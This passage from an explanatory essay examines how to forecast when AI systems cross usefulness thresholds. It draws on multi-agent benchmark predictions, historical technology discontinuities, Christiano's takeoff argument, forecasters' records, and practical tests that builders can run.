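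They also tested the formula on the web research benchmark with three models released after those in the experiment. All three have the same score on a general index of capability, so the formula made identical predictions for them.

| Arrangement | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
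| Centralized | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

For every new model, the formula ranked the hybrid team first, but another arrangement did better. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team did worse than a single agent. The formula predicted success rates fairly well, with an average error under eight points across all 15 predictions, but that error was enough to put the arrangements in the wrong order. In the original experiment, by contrast, the formula could rank the arrangements but did not predict their success rates well. For someone choosing a system, the average error is less informative than how often the forecast leads to the right choice and how much worse the results are when it doesn't.

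### How often technologies jump

When nobody can model the system, past cases are a rough starting point. AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 historical trends. It found ten events that clearly produced gains equal to more than 100 years of earlier progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the steamship *Great Eastern* and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

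About a third of the trends contained at least one large discontinuity. However, AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they might contain one, so a third is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

AI Impacts found about 0.001 large discontinuities per trend per year in historical data. If AI measures behaved like these trends, someone who followed 20 of them for five years would expect 0.1 large discontinuities. This rate is a weak basis for a forecast, because some of the historical trends span centuries in which little changed. AI measures also tend to move together, so following 20 of them doesn't give 20 independent chances of seeing a discontinuity.

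AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity sets an extreme standard in a fast-moving field. At the seven-month doubling time of METR's longer series, its minimum of ten years' progress at once would mean about 17 doublings, enough to turn a one-hour horizon into roughly 70 years of full-time work. An AI system could improve enough in one release to transform an industry and still fall far short of that minimum. The rarity of historical discontinuities is therefore evidence against enormous departures from trend, but not against smaller steps that could take a product past a threshold of usefulness.

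Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. A forecaster needs to decide in advance which measure matters, because after the event it is easy to find one that jumped.

### Do worse versions come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a general reason to expect warning in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds a system that transforms the economy, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system would already be valuable, so people would use it, invest in it and improve it. On this view, rapid growth should follow a period of slower growth that is already remarkable. Christiano specifically predicted that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one.

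The main counterargument is that the system might be missing a gear. A machine missing one part may do nothing until someone adds it, and then work immediately. If all the other components had become good in the meantime, adding the last one would release their combined value at once. Christiano considers this possible but is not convinced that technology usually develops this way.

Whether a threshold can be identified before it is crossed depends largely on whether a poor substitute for the missing component exists. Suppose a system's output is the product of the qualities of its five components, and four of them are at 0.9. If there is no substitute for the fifth, output is zero until someone adds a component of quality 0.9, which raises it to 0.59. If a person or a crude program can do the fifth job at quality 0.3, output is already 0.20. Adding the proper component still triples it,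 but users would have had a working version beforehand.

Competition makes such substitutes more likely, because a company that knows which part is missing has a reason to improvise a replacement. For example, language models made duller slides by writing code for more than a year before Google's slide generator appeared.

When changes improve a system only in combination, the intermediate versions may give little warning of the gain. In the earlier example of a model and harness designed for each other, either one alone made the system worse, so no sensible builder would have released a version with only one of them. Outsiders would have seen a sudden jump, and even the builder would not have expected it before testing the two together.

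A developer can also build and discard a worse version without releasing it. Christiano's argument therefore gives more reason to expect gradual progress across a whole economy, with many competing builders, than in the next release of a single product.

### The record of forecasters

People can combine trends, theory and knowledge of what laboratories are building, but their recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also thought the actual results on three other AI benchmarks unlikely.

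Their record has not clearly improved since. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is substantially underestimating progress.

A forecaster who understands a threshold perfectly can still expect it too late by underestimating the speed of progress, so these errors don't show that thresholds are impossible to foresee. In the favourable case above, someone who expects the failure rate to halve every 12 months will predict success above 50% after 19 months. If it halves every four months, the system will pass 50% after six months.

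The benchmark questions also share much of their uncertainty. Faster progress in reasoning would raise scores on several tests at once, so four surprises are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent mistakes would be. Even accurate benchmark forecasts give little indication of when a system will become useful. Someone who correctly extrapolated the Epoch Capabilities Index through late 2025 would have had no particular reason to predict that many programmers would change their habits that December.

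### Tests that builders can run

A builder who knows the components can ask how much the whole system would gain if one part improved, which is a narrower question than the one facing a forecaster of AI in general.

A team can test for a threshold before building a new component by having a person do that component's job. Suppose a team suspects that its agent needs a better checker. A person who knows the right answers can check the agent's work on a few dozen tasks. If the success rate hardly changes, a better automatic checker won't help yet. If it rises from, say, 31% to 78%, the team has found a possible threshold before building anything. Transferring learned attention patterns into an earlier Pythia model was the same kind of test, applied inside a model.

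The person will usually be better than any checker the team could build soon. To find out how good the checker has to be, the team can hide some of the person's verdicts at random, so that the agent learns of only half its errors, then three quarters, then 90%. A sharp rise in performance between two of these levels shows where the threshold lies for this model and harness. The team should repeat the test when either changes.

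Comparing single steps with finished tasks helps to find components that nobody has listed. If steps are improving on schedule but fewer tasks are completed than predicted, the team should examine the failed runs before postponing its forecast. In the earlier example, the team would find that the database connection failed in 60% of tasks, whereas with a longer task it would find errors spread across many steps.

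Any warning sign also needs a test for false alarms. If a team treats increasing use of a tool as a sign of coming success, it could run the agent with that tool returning useless results. If use still increases, it reflects a habit rather than an ability, much like the previous-token mechanism in Howe's blocked runs.

In One Useful Thing, Mollick suggests a simpler method for people who can't inspect a system's internals. They keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can't do today but almost can, and try them again whenever a new model appears. His example in 2024 was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. The list is useful for thresholds that benchmarks miss, because people choose tasks that would change how they work if AI could do them.

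A list of near misses is also likely to produce false crossings. Suppose a model completes a task 20% of the time. It will fail three attempts in a row about half the time, which puts the task on the list. An equally good new model then has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If the rule required at least eight successes in ten attempts, a model with the same 20% success rate would pass less than once in 10,000 tests.

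The list would be more useful as a forecast if it recorded how far each attempt gets. The owner should also repeat the tasks when the harness, tools or available data change, even if the model is the same. Otherwise, a gain from one of those changes will appear to come from the next model.
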